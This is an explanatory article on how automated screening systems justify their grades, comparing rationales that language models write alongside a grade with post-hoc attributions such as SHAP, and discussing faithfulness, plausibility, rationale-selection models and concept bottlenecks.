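# Explaining automated screening decisions: rationales written with the grade and explanations computed afterwards

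## Two ways to give a reason for a screening decision

Automated screening uses software to sort many cases by a grade, a score or a pass/fail decision that determines who gets further attention, an offer or treatment. Employers use it for job applications, lenders for loan files, schools for essays and hospitals for medical images. The people affected often want to know why they got their result. The system that grades the case can write out reasons in the same output as the grade, or a separate procedure can compute an explanation afterwards. Either kind of explanation can read well and still misstate what the system based the grade on.

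Take an employer that wants a payroll clerk and has several hundred applications. Its screener scores every applicant from 0 to 100, passes those at 70 or above to a recruiter and rejects the others. One applicant gets 40 and asks for the reason. If the screener writes its reasons along with the score, the answer might be this paragraph:

> The applicant has fourteen months of payroll experience, short of the three years specified in the posting, and lists no payroll software certification. The cover letter is clear, but the overall match to the role is weak.

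If the employer runs a separate explanation tool on the screener, the answer might be a bar chart with these values:

| Part of the application | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline (average score of past applicants) | 62 |
| Payroll experience | −13 |
| No software certification | −8 |
| Eighteen-month gap in employment | −6 |
| Degree | +5 |
| Final score | 40 |

The paragraph and the chart agree about experience and certification, but the chart also attributes a six-point loss to the eighteen-month gap in employment, which the paragraph doesn't mention. An applicant who spent those months on parental leave or in hospital would care most about that line. The screener may have marked the applicant down for the gap and left it out of the paragraph. Or the gap may have had no effect, and the tool that produced the chart may have attributed to it points that were lost for short experience, since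 people with gaps tend to have less experience. Finding out which happened requires evidence from outside both explanations.

Real applicants often get less than this. Candidate Skills Match, a tool from the software company Workday, compares the skills in a job posting with those in a CV and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low, according to Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (2026). Applicants are suing Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate, but have not yet proved any of their claims. *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International's July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, with little or no explanation of how it calculated them.

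### Scoring models and language models

The payroll screener could be either of two kinds of software. One is a classifier, a term used loosely here to include scoring models. It takes a fixed list of features (months of experience, certification yes or no, months out of work) and computes a number from them with a formula that its developers fitted to past cases. In credit scoring, the formula is usually a large collection of small decision trees whose outputs are added together, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes. The classifier outputs only a number, so any explanation has to be produced separately.

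A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A score such as "40" is one or two tokens in this sequence, so it is computed from the text before it and cannot have been affected by the text after it. The software often picks tokens by a weighted random draw, so the same application can get 40 on one run and 55 on the next. To produce each token, the model also computes large arrays of internal numbers, called activations. These don't appear in the text, but researchers with access to the model can measure them to investigate whether the score was already fixed before the model began writing its reasons.

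### Joint rationales and post-hoc explanations

A joint rationale is a set of reasons that the model produces in the same output as the grade. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for résumé screening, for example, one call to a language model returns a score, an explanation and feedback. The order matters because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. Let *x* be the application, *y* the grade and *r* the reasons. In a grade-first rationale, the model draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), so the reasons depend on the grade already chosen. In a reason-first rationale, it draws *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*) and then *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), so the grade can depend on the reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses the older names for these orders, predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict.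 Chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before an answer, is reason-first.

Hiring studies use both orders, often without commenting on the choice. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), the model must list ten candidates in order of fit, giving each one's rank and identifier before a short justification. This is grade-first for each candidate, but not for the list as a whole, because the model has already written the justification for the top candidate when it chooses the second. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), the model compares two résumés, and one of the prompts requires one or two sentences of justification before the final decision. This is reason-first, although the wording of the instruction, "briefly justify your choice", implies that the model has already chosen.

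A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, or a separate call to a model, after the decision is made. The bar chart is an example. It shows a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known family of feature attributions is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide the difference between one output and a baseline among the parts of the input. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that an employer or lender who uses such a tool has two systems to worry about, the one that decides and the one that explains. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applies both kinds of explanation to one grading job, scoring classroom transcripts, using SHAP values and language-model rationales.

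The literature uses "post-hoc" in at least three ways, so the same reasons can count as post-hoc in one paper and as the opposite in another. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses it for methods that explain a model after training, in contrast to models designed to be understandable from the start. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) uses it for reasons that a language model writes after its answer, in contrast to chain-of-thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses it for chain-of-thought itself, when the model's answer was determined before the reasoning began. Here, as in the previous paragraph, "post-hoc explanation" means only an explanation produced by a separate procedure or call after the decision. Reasons that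 follow the grade in the same output are called a grade-first rationale, and the situation that Cox and colleagues describe is called pre-commitment.

Some cases are hard to separate. Suppose the screener returns only a score of 40, and the next day a recruiter gives the same model the application and the score and asks for reasons. By the definition this is a post-hoc explanation, although the computation is close to that of a grade-first rationale. But the model gave the 40 without being asked for reasons, whereas the prompt for a joint rationale already includes that request when the model grades. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision.

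Another mixed case is becoming common in lending. A classifier scores the loan, SHAP computes how much each feature contributed to the score, and a language model turns those numbers into prose for the customer. The result looks like the payroll paragraph but is entirely post-hoc. Both the attribution and the wording can be wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models can distort a sound attribution by leaving things out or inventing causal claims.

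### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations mainly by their faithfulness and plausibility, a distinction most of them take from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausibility is how far it convinces a human reader. If the screener did mark the applicant down for the gap, the payroll paragraph is plausible but, on that point, unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

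An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Madsen and colleagues cite an employer that rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they did not mention floor-buffing. A faithful explanation of one of those rejections would have seemed absurd to any reader, which would have been useful because it would have exposed the problem with the criterion.

A reader cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it, so human ratings measure plausibility. They extend the warning to studies that test whether explanations help people perform better. A tool could, for example, highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions,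 even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and must leave something out, so someone can find a case where any given method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for measures of how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. For the payroll screener, it makes sense to ask how often, and for which applicants, its paragraphs omit something that affected the score.

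### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness that are often conflated. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects the model's decision process. Causal faithfulness is whether the grade depends on the written reasons, so that different reasons would have led to a different grade.

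Neither a grade-first rationale nor the bar chart can be causally faithful, because both were produced after the grade of 40. Both can still have explanatory faithfulness, since a description made afterwards may be accurate. A reason-first rationale can have both properties, but neither is guaranteed. Suppose a reason-first screener cites short experience, which really does drive its scores, but it would have given 40 even with the paragraph blanked out. The reasons are accurate but do not affect the grade. Now suppose that the gap in employment makes the model more likely to write "the overall match to the role is weak", and that this phrase lowers the score. Rewriting the phrase raises the score, so the grade does depend on the reasons, but the applicant who reads them learns nothing about the gap.

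Siegel and colleagues recommend measuring causal and explanatory faithfulness separately, partly because of such cases. As models improve, they may handle more tasks without written reasoning, which makes it hard to ensure that their answers depend on the reasons they write. A model could also come to use words differently from people, through drift or pressure from training, so that its answer depends on a text whose ordinary meaning is misleading. To test causal faithfulness, a researcher edits the reasons and checks whether the grade changes. The test for explanatory faithfulness usually involves editing the application and, if the grade changes, checking whether the reasons change to match.

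Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests on inputs and outputs measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to pass such tests, but passing proves little, because the answer and the explanation could still come from different internal processes. Siegel and colleagues reply that if an edit to the input shifts the output, then the decision does depend on that input in that context, whatever happens inside the model. This is correct, and it is enough for an applicant who wants to know whether the gap lowered their score. A developer who wants to know how the gap came to affect the score probably also needs an account of the model's internals.

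### Who needs the explanation, and for what

Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the groups that ask for explanations, including the people a decision affects, the decision-makers who use the system, regulators and developers. They also sort the questions these groups ask. Answering "Why this result?" requires something like the bar chart, while answering "How could I get a different result?" requires a statement of what would have to change.

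The rejected applicant mostly asks the second question, or wants grounds to contest the answer. For that, the explanation must get the facts of the application right and identify what would have changed the outcome, but it need not be true of the labour market as a whole. Martens and colleagues make a similar point about credit. Asking why the system refused a loan is different from asking why the applicant is not creditworthy, because a model may rely on a proxy that predicts the outcome well without causing it. The applicant also has an interest in knowing that the employer chose the cut-off of 70, which turned the model's score of 40 into a rejection. Neither the paragraph nor the chart includes this.

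A recruiter who reviews the screener's work wants to know whether 40 is the right score. The stated reasons therefore need to be true of the applicant, and the recruiter can check the fourteen months against the résumé. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people in this position treat a model's reasons as arguments to weigh instead of reports on its reasoning. A paragraph of true and relevant claims would then be useful even if the model had used something else. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with the suggestion. The two claims can both be right, depending on what the recruiter does next. The paragraph is a useful checklist if the recruiter reads the résumé and forms an independent judgement. But a recruiter who trusts the score because the stated reasons are true will miss an unstated penalty for the gap.

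Auditors look for patterns across many applicants, and for them the serious fault in an explanation is leaving something out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an explanation that marks the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" as important to a hiring recommendation, which would alert an auditor to a bias that nobody had thought to measure. A written rationale is unlikely to mention such a bias. Even an accurate explanation can hide one. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan amount, but does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man.

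To repair the mechanism, the developer needs explanations that describe it accurately across the whole range of cases. Developers can handle technical detail, but unstable explanations are a problem for them. Martens and colleagues note that approximate SHAP, run twice on the same case with different random seeds, can identify different features as important, so a developer who trusts a single run may spend a week working on the wrong feature.

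The employer has its own interests in how a decision is explained. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) write that users want transparency so they can judge whether a system deserves trust, while the organisations that deploy it may want to lead users into some action or increase use of the system. A paragraph that helps the applicant accept the rejection serves the employer whether or not it is faithful, and the employer and the vendor, not the applicant, choose what kind of explanation the screener gives.

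## How a model produces a grade and its rationale together

The table lists five designs for a model that produces a grade and its reasons together. The design determines whether the reasons can affect the grade. As before, *x* is the application, *y* the grade and *r* the reasons; *z* is the words that the model selects from the application, and *c* is a list of named concepts, such as "irregular border" for a mole. An arrow means that one item can influence another while the model processes a case.

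| Design | Factorisation | Possible influences |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-first rationale | *p*(*r* ∣ *x*) *p*(*y* ∣ *x*, *r*) | *x* → *r*, *r* → *y*, *x* → *y* |
| Grade-first rationale | *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) *p*(*r* ∣ *x*, *y*) | *x* → *y*, *x* → *r*, *y* → *r* |
| Two outputs from a shared network | *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) *p*(*r* ∣ *x*) | *x* → *y*, *x* → *r* |
| Select-then-predict | *p*(*z* ∣ *x*) *p*(*y* ∣ *z*) | *x* → *z* → *y* |
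| Concept bottleneck | *p*(*c* ∣ *x*) *p*(*y* ∣ *c*) | *x* → *c* → *y* |

### Written reasons before or after the grade

A language model generates its tokens in order, so whichever it writes second, the grade or the rationale, is conditioned on the first. The joint distribution of grade and rationale, *p*(*y*, *r* | *x*), doesn't show this order, because the chain rule of probability allows it to be expanded either way. Sun writes the general formula for self-explaining models in this joint form, without specifying an order.

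In a reason-first design, the model generates the grade from both its paragraph and the whole application. The probability of each grade is therefore an average over all the paragraphs that the model might have written:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ*ᵣ* *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

If the probability of a grade, *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), is the same for every rationale *r*, the rationale has no effect on the grade. If it varies a lot, an applicant's grade depends partly on which rationale the model wrote. In either case, a gap in employment can lower the grade directly, through *x* → *y*, without appearing in the rationale. An evidence-locking prompt, which tells the model to settle its evidence before grading, does not prevent this. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations to detect pre-commitment, in which the model settles on a grade before writing the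 rationale.

### Exam and essay graders

*Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for grading school science exams. The researchers had ChatGPT grade students' answers and explain the grades, corrected some of the results, and used them to train a smaller model. The smaller model writes the grade, then a semicolon, then the rationale.

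The smaller model learned partly from reasons ChatGPT wrote to justify marks that humans had given. Where ChatGPT's mark differed from the human one, the researchers could give it the human mark and ask for reasons again. In one case, ChatGPT had awarded a point to a student who asked how much solution to pour. When told the mark was zero, it wrote that the same answer contained little or no relevant information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the human mark is wrong, this procedure forces ChatGPT to produce reasons that may not make sense. Their human evaluation includes a criterion called faithfulness, which covers whether a rationale applies the right marking rule for its score but not how the model arrived at that score.

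The smaller model's agreement with human markers was 0.72 on quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. ChatGPT reached 0.64, and the best classifier that output only a mark reached 0.82. These systems used different underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing reasons on agreement.

*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (Do, Ryu and Lee, 2025) makes a closer comparison on about 13,000 school essays, training the same type of model to output its score and rationale in each order. Agreement with human scores was 0.711 with the score first, 0.682 with the rationale first and 0.664 with no rationale. Since a score-first model has not written a rationale when it generates the score, its gain over the version without rationales must have come from training, where learning to write rationales changed the weights that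 also compute the score. The gain is small by outside standards, as an earlier system that used no rationales reached 0.705. The prompt also includes an instruction to assign the score "based on the generated rationale", which is misleading because the model has not yet written one.

The model learned to write rationales from examples by Llama 3.1, a larger language model that received each essay with its human scores and wrote a sentence to justify each score. Llama could not reproduce those scores when it graded the essays itself, and its agreement with the human scores was only 0.401.

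Other essay graders put the reasons first. *RDBE* (Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani, 2024) reports that giving the reasoning first improved scoring over a fine-tuned baseline, so the best order for accuracy may depend on the model and the training data. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), the model explains why the essay should not get the next lower or next higher score, then gives its final score. But the model needs a provisional score to know which neighbouring scores to argue against, and its reasons may mostly defend that score.

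An exam grader described as producing a grade and rationale together may also compute the rationale afterwards. In *ExASAG*, Törnqvist, Mahamud and colleagues (2023) set out to predict whether answers in a university data-mining course were satisfactory and "simultaneously" produce rationales. Their grader is a classifier that outputs only the grade. An attribution method, either SHAP or integrated gradients, then scores the words of the answer, and the software uses those scores to select sentences as the rationale. Two annotators also marked the passages that justified their own grades. The system's selection and the annotators' overlapped by more than half in 46% of answers with SHAP and 45% with integrated gradients. Törnqvist and colleagues rightly call this overlap a measure of plausibility.

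### One network with two outputs, and Reason2Decide

Some developers train one network both to predict the grade and to write the reasons. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors, and here the loss combines the two tasks:

*L* = α *L*(grade) + (1 − α) *L*(reasons)

In the simplest version, the model produces the grade from one prompt and the reasons from another, and neither prompt includes the other's output. The two outputs share only the application and the model's weights, so they can contradict each other. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a baseline model for medical triage. In its rationale, the model wrote that an infant's gasping and fever required immediate evaluation, but it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours.

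Their own system, Reason2Decide, is meant to prevent this by giving the model its label before it writes the reasons. The data come from a telephone health line in Alberta, Canada, where nurses write a note about each caller and choose one of twelve recommendations, from home care to going to an emergency department immediately. The researchers trained versions of T5, a family of language models, on about 171,000 notes and tested them on 9,700.

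Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns only to write rationales, by minimising −log *p*(*r\** | *x*), where *r\** is the reference rationale for the note. In the second, it also learns to predict labels, and the prompt for the rationale now includes a label. If that label always came from the nurse, the model would get no practice in explaining its own predictions, some of which are wrong. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. The researchers reduce it with scheduled sampling: the prompt contains the model's own prediction with probability π, and the nurse's choice otherwise. They keep π at 0 for the first 5% of training, then raise it steadily to a maximum of 0.9 a little before the 60% mark. In use, the model predicts a label, then writes the rationale from a second prompt containing the note and that label.

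Scheduled sampling can inadvertently teach the model to disregard its own label when it writes a rationale, because the target text is always *r\**, which explains the nurse's choice. If the model predicts home care for a patient whom the nurse sent to an emergency department, training pushes it to write an argument for emergency treatment after the label "home care". When the researchers removed scheduled sampling from the mid-sized model, the scores for its triage rationales barely changed, while its score for the labels fell from 59.9 to 57.3.

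These label scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which gives rare recommendations the same weight as common ones. The largest Reason2Decide model scored 60.6, compared with 59.4 for the best two-output baseline and 56.9 for a model that learned only labels, whose results varied widely between runs. Skipping the first stage lowered the mid-sized model's score by 1.7 points, so training it to write rationales first seems to have helped it predict labels.

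None of the scores for the rationales measures faithfulness. BERTScore compares a rationale's meaning with that of the reference, and BLEU counts the word sequences they share. A judge model also rated the rationale's overlap with the reference, whether its facts appeared in the note, and whether it supported the predicted label. A rationale could score well on all of these no matter how the model arrived at the label. The label in the second prompt could come from any source, even a random one, and the model would write its reasons by the same process. Hasan and colleagues want to add human evaluation, but that would mainly measure plausibility.

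The reference rationales also don't directly record the reasons for the original decisions. For the main experiments, a language model wrote them after receiving the note and the nurse's recommendation. In one earache case, the nurse recorded the guideline item that applied, moderate or severe pain despite inadequate treatment. The language model wrote that severe ear pain needs timely evaluation to prevent complications. The nurse's entry is probably close to the actual reason for the recommendation, whereas the generated text is a general argument for it.

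### Select-then-predict models

A written rationale can be irrelevant to the grade because the model has the whole application to work from. Select-then-predict models remove this possibility by giving the grader only an extract. In the original version, by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, a selector network marks some words of a text and a grader network receives only those words. Let *mₜ* be 1 if the selector marks word *t* and 0 if it does not, *y* the correct rating and *ŷ* the grader's prediction. Training minimises the expected value of

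(*ŷ* − *y*)² + λ₁ Σ *mₜ* + λ₂ Σ |*mₜ* − *mₜ*₋₁|

The first term penalises wrong ratings, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered words, which pushes the selector towards phrases. The selector learns from whether the grader can predict the rating from the words it selects, without labels marking which words are good reasons.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. The figure was 81% for an attention model, which weights words instead of removing them. By this measure, the selections made sense to people. The argument that they are also faithful rests on the model's design. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu,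 Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction.

That guarantee applies to the grader, but the selector processes the whole application. In a payroll screener of this kind, the selector could respond to the gap in employment by passing on only the applicant's weakest sentences. The grader would then give a low score without receiving the line about the gap. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this a dominant selector in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*.

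The selector can also encode the grade in its choice of words. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that passes on a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other, so the grader only needs to learn which mark stands for which class. Such a code can develop by accident. Liu and colleagues show a model that correctly classified a review of a beer's aroma as negative after selecting only a hyphen. They suggest that the selector may at first pick hyphens for negative reviews by chance. The grader then learns to treat hyphens as negative, which makes the selector more likely to pick them.

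Jacovi and Goldberg tested how much information such codes could carry by discarding the words and keeping only the positions of the selected ones. A separate classifier given these positions correctly predicted a Lei-style model's decisions on 69% of film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. On a medical dataset, the result was no better than chance. The film result doesn't prove that the grader used the positions, since the most telling phrases might appear in different places in positive and negative reviews. But a user cannot assume that the selected words influenced the grade through their ordinary meaning.

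Most fixes try to prevent codes from helping the selector. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* adds a rival selector that looks for evidence of the same class in texts that do not belong to it. The rival can easily match punctuation, so punctuation no longer helps the original selector. Liu and colleagues first train another grader on complete texts, freeze it, and require that it too can predict the right label from the selected words. A grader trained on complete reviews is unlikely to classify a lone hyphen as a complaint. Their method improved overlap with human selections by up to 8.6% over earlier methods, although overlap again measures plausibility.

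*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues that a powerful enough selector can get around this sort of repair. The selector can choose a sensible passage and add the text's first word to signal a positive grade or its first two words to signal a negative one, and the grader can rely on that signal alone. The problem persists with more capable components, as *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) finds that pretrained language models in this design often select many meaningless tokens. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) nevertheless repeats the original guarantee for Lei and colleagues' design, that restricting the classifier to the rationale ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. That is true, but a selected token, such as a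 hyphen, can determine the grade without being a reason for it.

*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) describes a model that makes a prediction from each sentence on its own, without a separate selector. It gives the most confident prediction as its answer and the sentence behind it as its rationale. When checking claims against Wikipedia, the model was 90% accurate, about the same as a standard model. On film reviews, which contain evidence on both sides, it was 61% accurate, compared with 90% for the standard model. Job applications probably contain evidence on both sides too. Glockner and colleagues also note that the method does not show which parts of the chosen sentence mattered.

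Jacovi and Goldberg's own solution, predict-select-verify, drops the requirement that the grader see only the selected text. *This Reads Like That* (2023) explains that the model first classifies the full text, then adds words to a selection until they are enough to produce the same prediction. Accuracy does not suffer, and the selection is openly presented as evidence for a decision already made. But because the grader had the full text, the method cannot guarantee that the unselected words had no effect on the grade.

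### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models first estimate the values of concepts that people have named, then compute the grade from those estimates alone, so the input can affect the grade only through them. A model for photographs of moles might estimate whether the border is irregular and the colour uneven, then use those estimates to compute the risk of cancer. If a doctor sees that the border is regular, they can correct the estimate and see how the computed risk changes.

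The trouble is that the scores can contain more than their names suggest. A border is either irregular or not, but the model usually gives a decimal such as 0.71 or 0.74. If the small difference helps to predict cancer, training will encourage the model to use it, perhaps to signal that the photograph contains a ruler. The doctor would see only that the border is probably irregular. Researchers call this leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it for each concept as

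max(0, *I*(*cᵢ*, *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*cᵢ\**, *y*)/*H*(*y*))

where *cᵢ* is the model's score for a concept, *cᵢ\** its true value, *I* the information that one quantity carries about another, and *H*(*y*) the total uncertainty about the grade. A positive result means that the score reveals more about the grade than the concept itself does. Since the formula examines one concept at a time, it can miss a code spread over several.

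Other tests measure accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a model with the best possible predictor that has only the true concepts. If the model does better, and it predicts only from its concept scores, those scores must contain information beyond the concepts. Correcting a wrong score by hand can then make the prediction worse, because the correction also erases that extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels no longer describe the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy on a set of ten image categories. One design that computes the category from continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

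The obvious fix is to round each score to yes or no before computing the grade. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc bottleneck. Rounding limits how much information each score can carry, but it does not ensure that a "yes" means the labelled concept is present. It can also reduce accuracy if the concept list omits something important. Some designers therefore add a direct route from the input to the grade, restoring the arrow *x* → *y* that the bottleneck removed. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), forcing such models to use only their concepts can make them substantially less accurate.

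A low leakage score is not enough to show that the grade came from the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs, and 0.002 for one called ECBM. But ECBM's labels come from the image and bypass the concepts, which explains the low figure.

### What a single act of generation guarantees

When a model writes its reasons in the same output as the grade, the reasons at least come from the same weights, input and run as the grade. If a vendor updates its screener every month, a later request for reasons may go to a model that would have given the applicant a different score. Scores also vary from run to run, so a later call may be used to explain a 40 when it would have produced a different score.

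Reason2Decide has only some of these advantages. It uses the same weights for the label and the rationale but generates them in two separate calls. Strictly speaking, its rationale is therefore a post-hoc explanation, although Hasan and colleagues class the system as self-explaining.

None of this guarantees that the reasons in the text produced the grade. Sharing weights connects the two only loosely, since a large model uses the same weights for many unrelated tasks. A model trained on justifications of other people's grades, as Reason2Decide and Do and colleagues' essay grader are, learns what people or other models tend to say about such grades. It can repeat those reasons whether or not they describe how it computed its own grade. In the payroll case, the model could cite short experience for a score of 40 even if a gap in employment had lowered the score, because short experience is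 easy to cite and few recruiters would write that they had marked someone down for a gap.

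## How SHAP and other after-the-fact explanations are computed

In its general form, SHAP runs the screener many times on altered versions of an application and calculates from the scores how much each feature contributed. It does not use any reasons that the screener writes. The result depends on the screener and on what the software substitutes for the features it removes, so two reasonable choices of substitute can give an applicant different reasons for the same score.

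### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule divides the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. For a screener, the participants are the features of the application, and the proceeds are the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. Let *v*(*T*) be the score to expect when only the features in the set *T* are known. With no features known, this is the average score, and with all of them known it is the applicant's own score. The calculation adds the features one at a time and records how much *v* changes with each. The change often depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For feature *i* out of *M* features, this gives

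φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*T*|! (*M* − |*T*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*) ]

The sum runs over every set *T* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*T*| is the number of features in *T*. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *T* come before *i*.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the contributions to add up to the whole gap. Symmetry gives equal contributions to two features that add the same amount to every set. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes *v*. Linearity means that if a score is the sum of two models' outputs, a feature's contribution to the score is the sum of its contributions to the two outputs.

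*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and justified it with a set of properties. One is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's SHAP value cannot fall. Older measures for decision trees lack this property. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) altered a small model of disease risk so that coughing mattered more, and several standard measures then rated coughing as less important.

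These guarantees all apply to *v*, but they don't determine how to calculate *v*(*T*) when some features are missing. Most screeners cannot score an application with blanks.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Take a simplified payroll screener that uses one feature, *S*, which is 1 if the applicant passed a skills test and 0 if not:

*f* = 40 + 40*S*

The file also contains the applicant's postcode, *P*, coded 1 or 0 for two districts. The formula does not use *P*, but in the past data *P* always equals *S*, because everyone from district 1 passed the test and everyone from district 0 failed. Half the applicants come from each district, so the average score is 60. The rejected applicant failed the test, lives in district 0 and scores 40, which is 20 points below the average. This shortfall is to be divided between the two features.

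Independent fill-in, also called marginal or interventional, draws the missing value from all past applicants, whatever the known values are. Conditional fill-in, also called observational, draws it only from past applicants who match the known values. The two methods give different expected scores when only the postcode is known:

| Known features | *v* with independent fill-in | *v* with conditional fill-in |
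|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| *S* = 0 | 40 | 40 |
| *P* = 0 | 60 | 40 |
| *S* = 0 and *P* = 0 | 40 | 40 |

With independent fill-in, the test result lowers the expected score by 20 whether it comes first or second, and the postcode never changes the expected score. The contributions are therefore −20 for *S* and 0 for *P*. With conditional fill-in, whichever feature comes first gets the full −20 and the second gets 0, because each can be inferred from the other. Averaging the two orders gives −10 for each, even though the score was computed without the postcode.

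This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the postcode changes *v* under conditional fill-in. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through an example with the same structure and conclude that independent fill-in is correct. They treat the problem as a causal question about how a piece of software's output changes when someone sets one input and leaves the others alone. The features' relationships outside the computer are irrelevant to that question.

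Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem with real data. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten available features, and conditional fill-in gave non-zero contributions to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature. They also found conditional fill-in unreliable when few past cases match. If every value in a case is unique in the data, fixing any one feature leaves only the case itself, and all the features get equal contributions.

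Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that independent and conditional fill-in suit different purposes. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent fill-in, because conditional fill-in had spread credit to features with little or no effect on the model. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional fill-in identified more of the 40 genes, because it also credited relevant ones that the model had left out. A biologist looking for genes to study would therefore prefer conditional fill-in, but independent fill-in is the right choice for explaining an employer's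 model to a rejected applicant.

The drawback of independent fill-in is that, to calculate *v* when only *P* = 0 is known, the software has to score people from district 0 who passed the test, and there are none in the data. Two other formulas, 40 + 40*P* and 40 + 40*SP*, give every real applicant the same score as the original. Independent fill-in distinguishes the three formulas, giving the rejected applicant's postcode 0 under the original, −20 under 40 + 40*P* and −10 under 40 + 40*SP*. Conditional fill-in gives −10 to each feature under all three, so it cannot distinguish a screener that grades by postcode from one that grades by test result.

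But independent fill-in separates them only by scoring applicants who never occur. Under 40 + 40*SP*, postcode gets −10 because the formula would score a passing applicant from district 0 at 40 instead of 80. If the formula was fitted to past data, no example determined that score. The explanation is true of the model, but part of it describes behaviour that has never affected anyone.

Chen and colleagues point out that conditional fill-in can help auditors because it can give credit to a sensitive feature that developers excluded but that other features stand in for. In the example, though, comparing the two districts' average scores, 80 and 40, would show the disparity more clearly.

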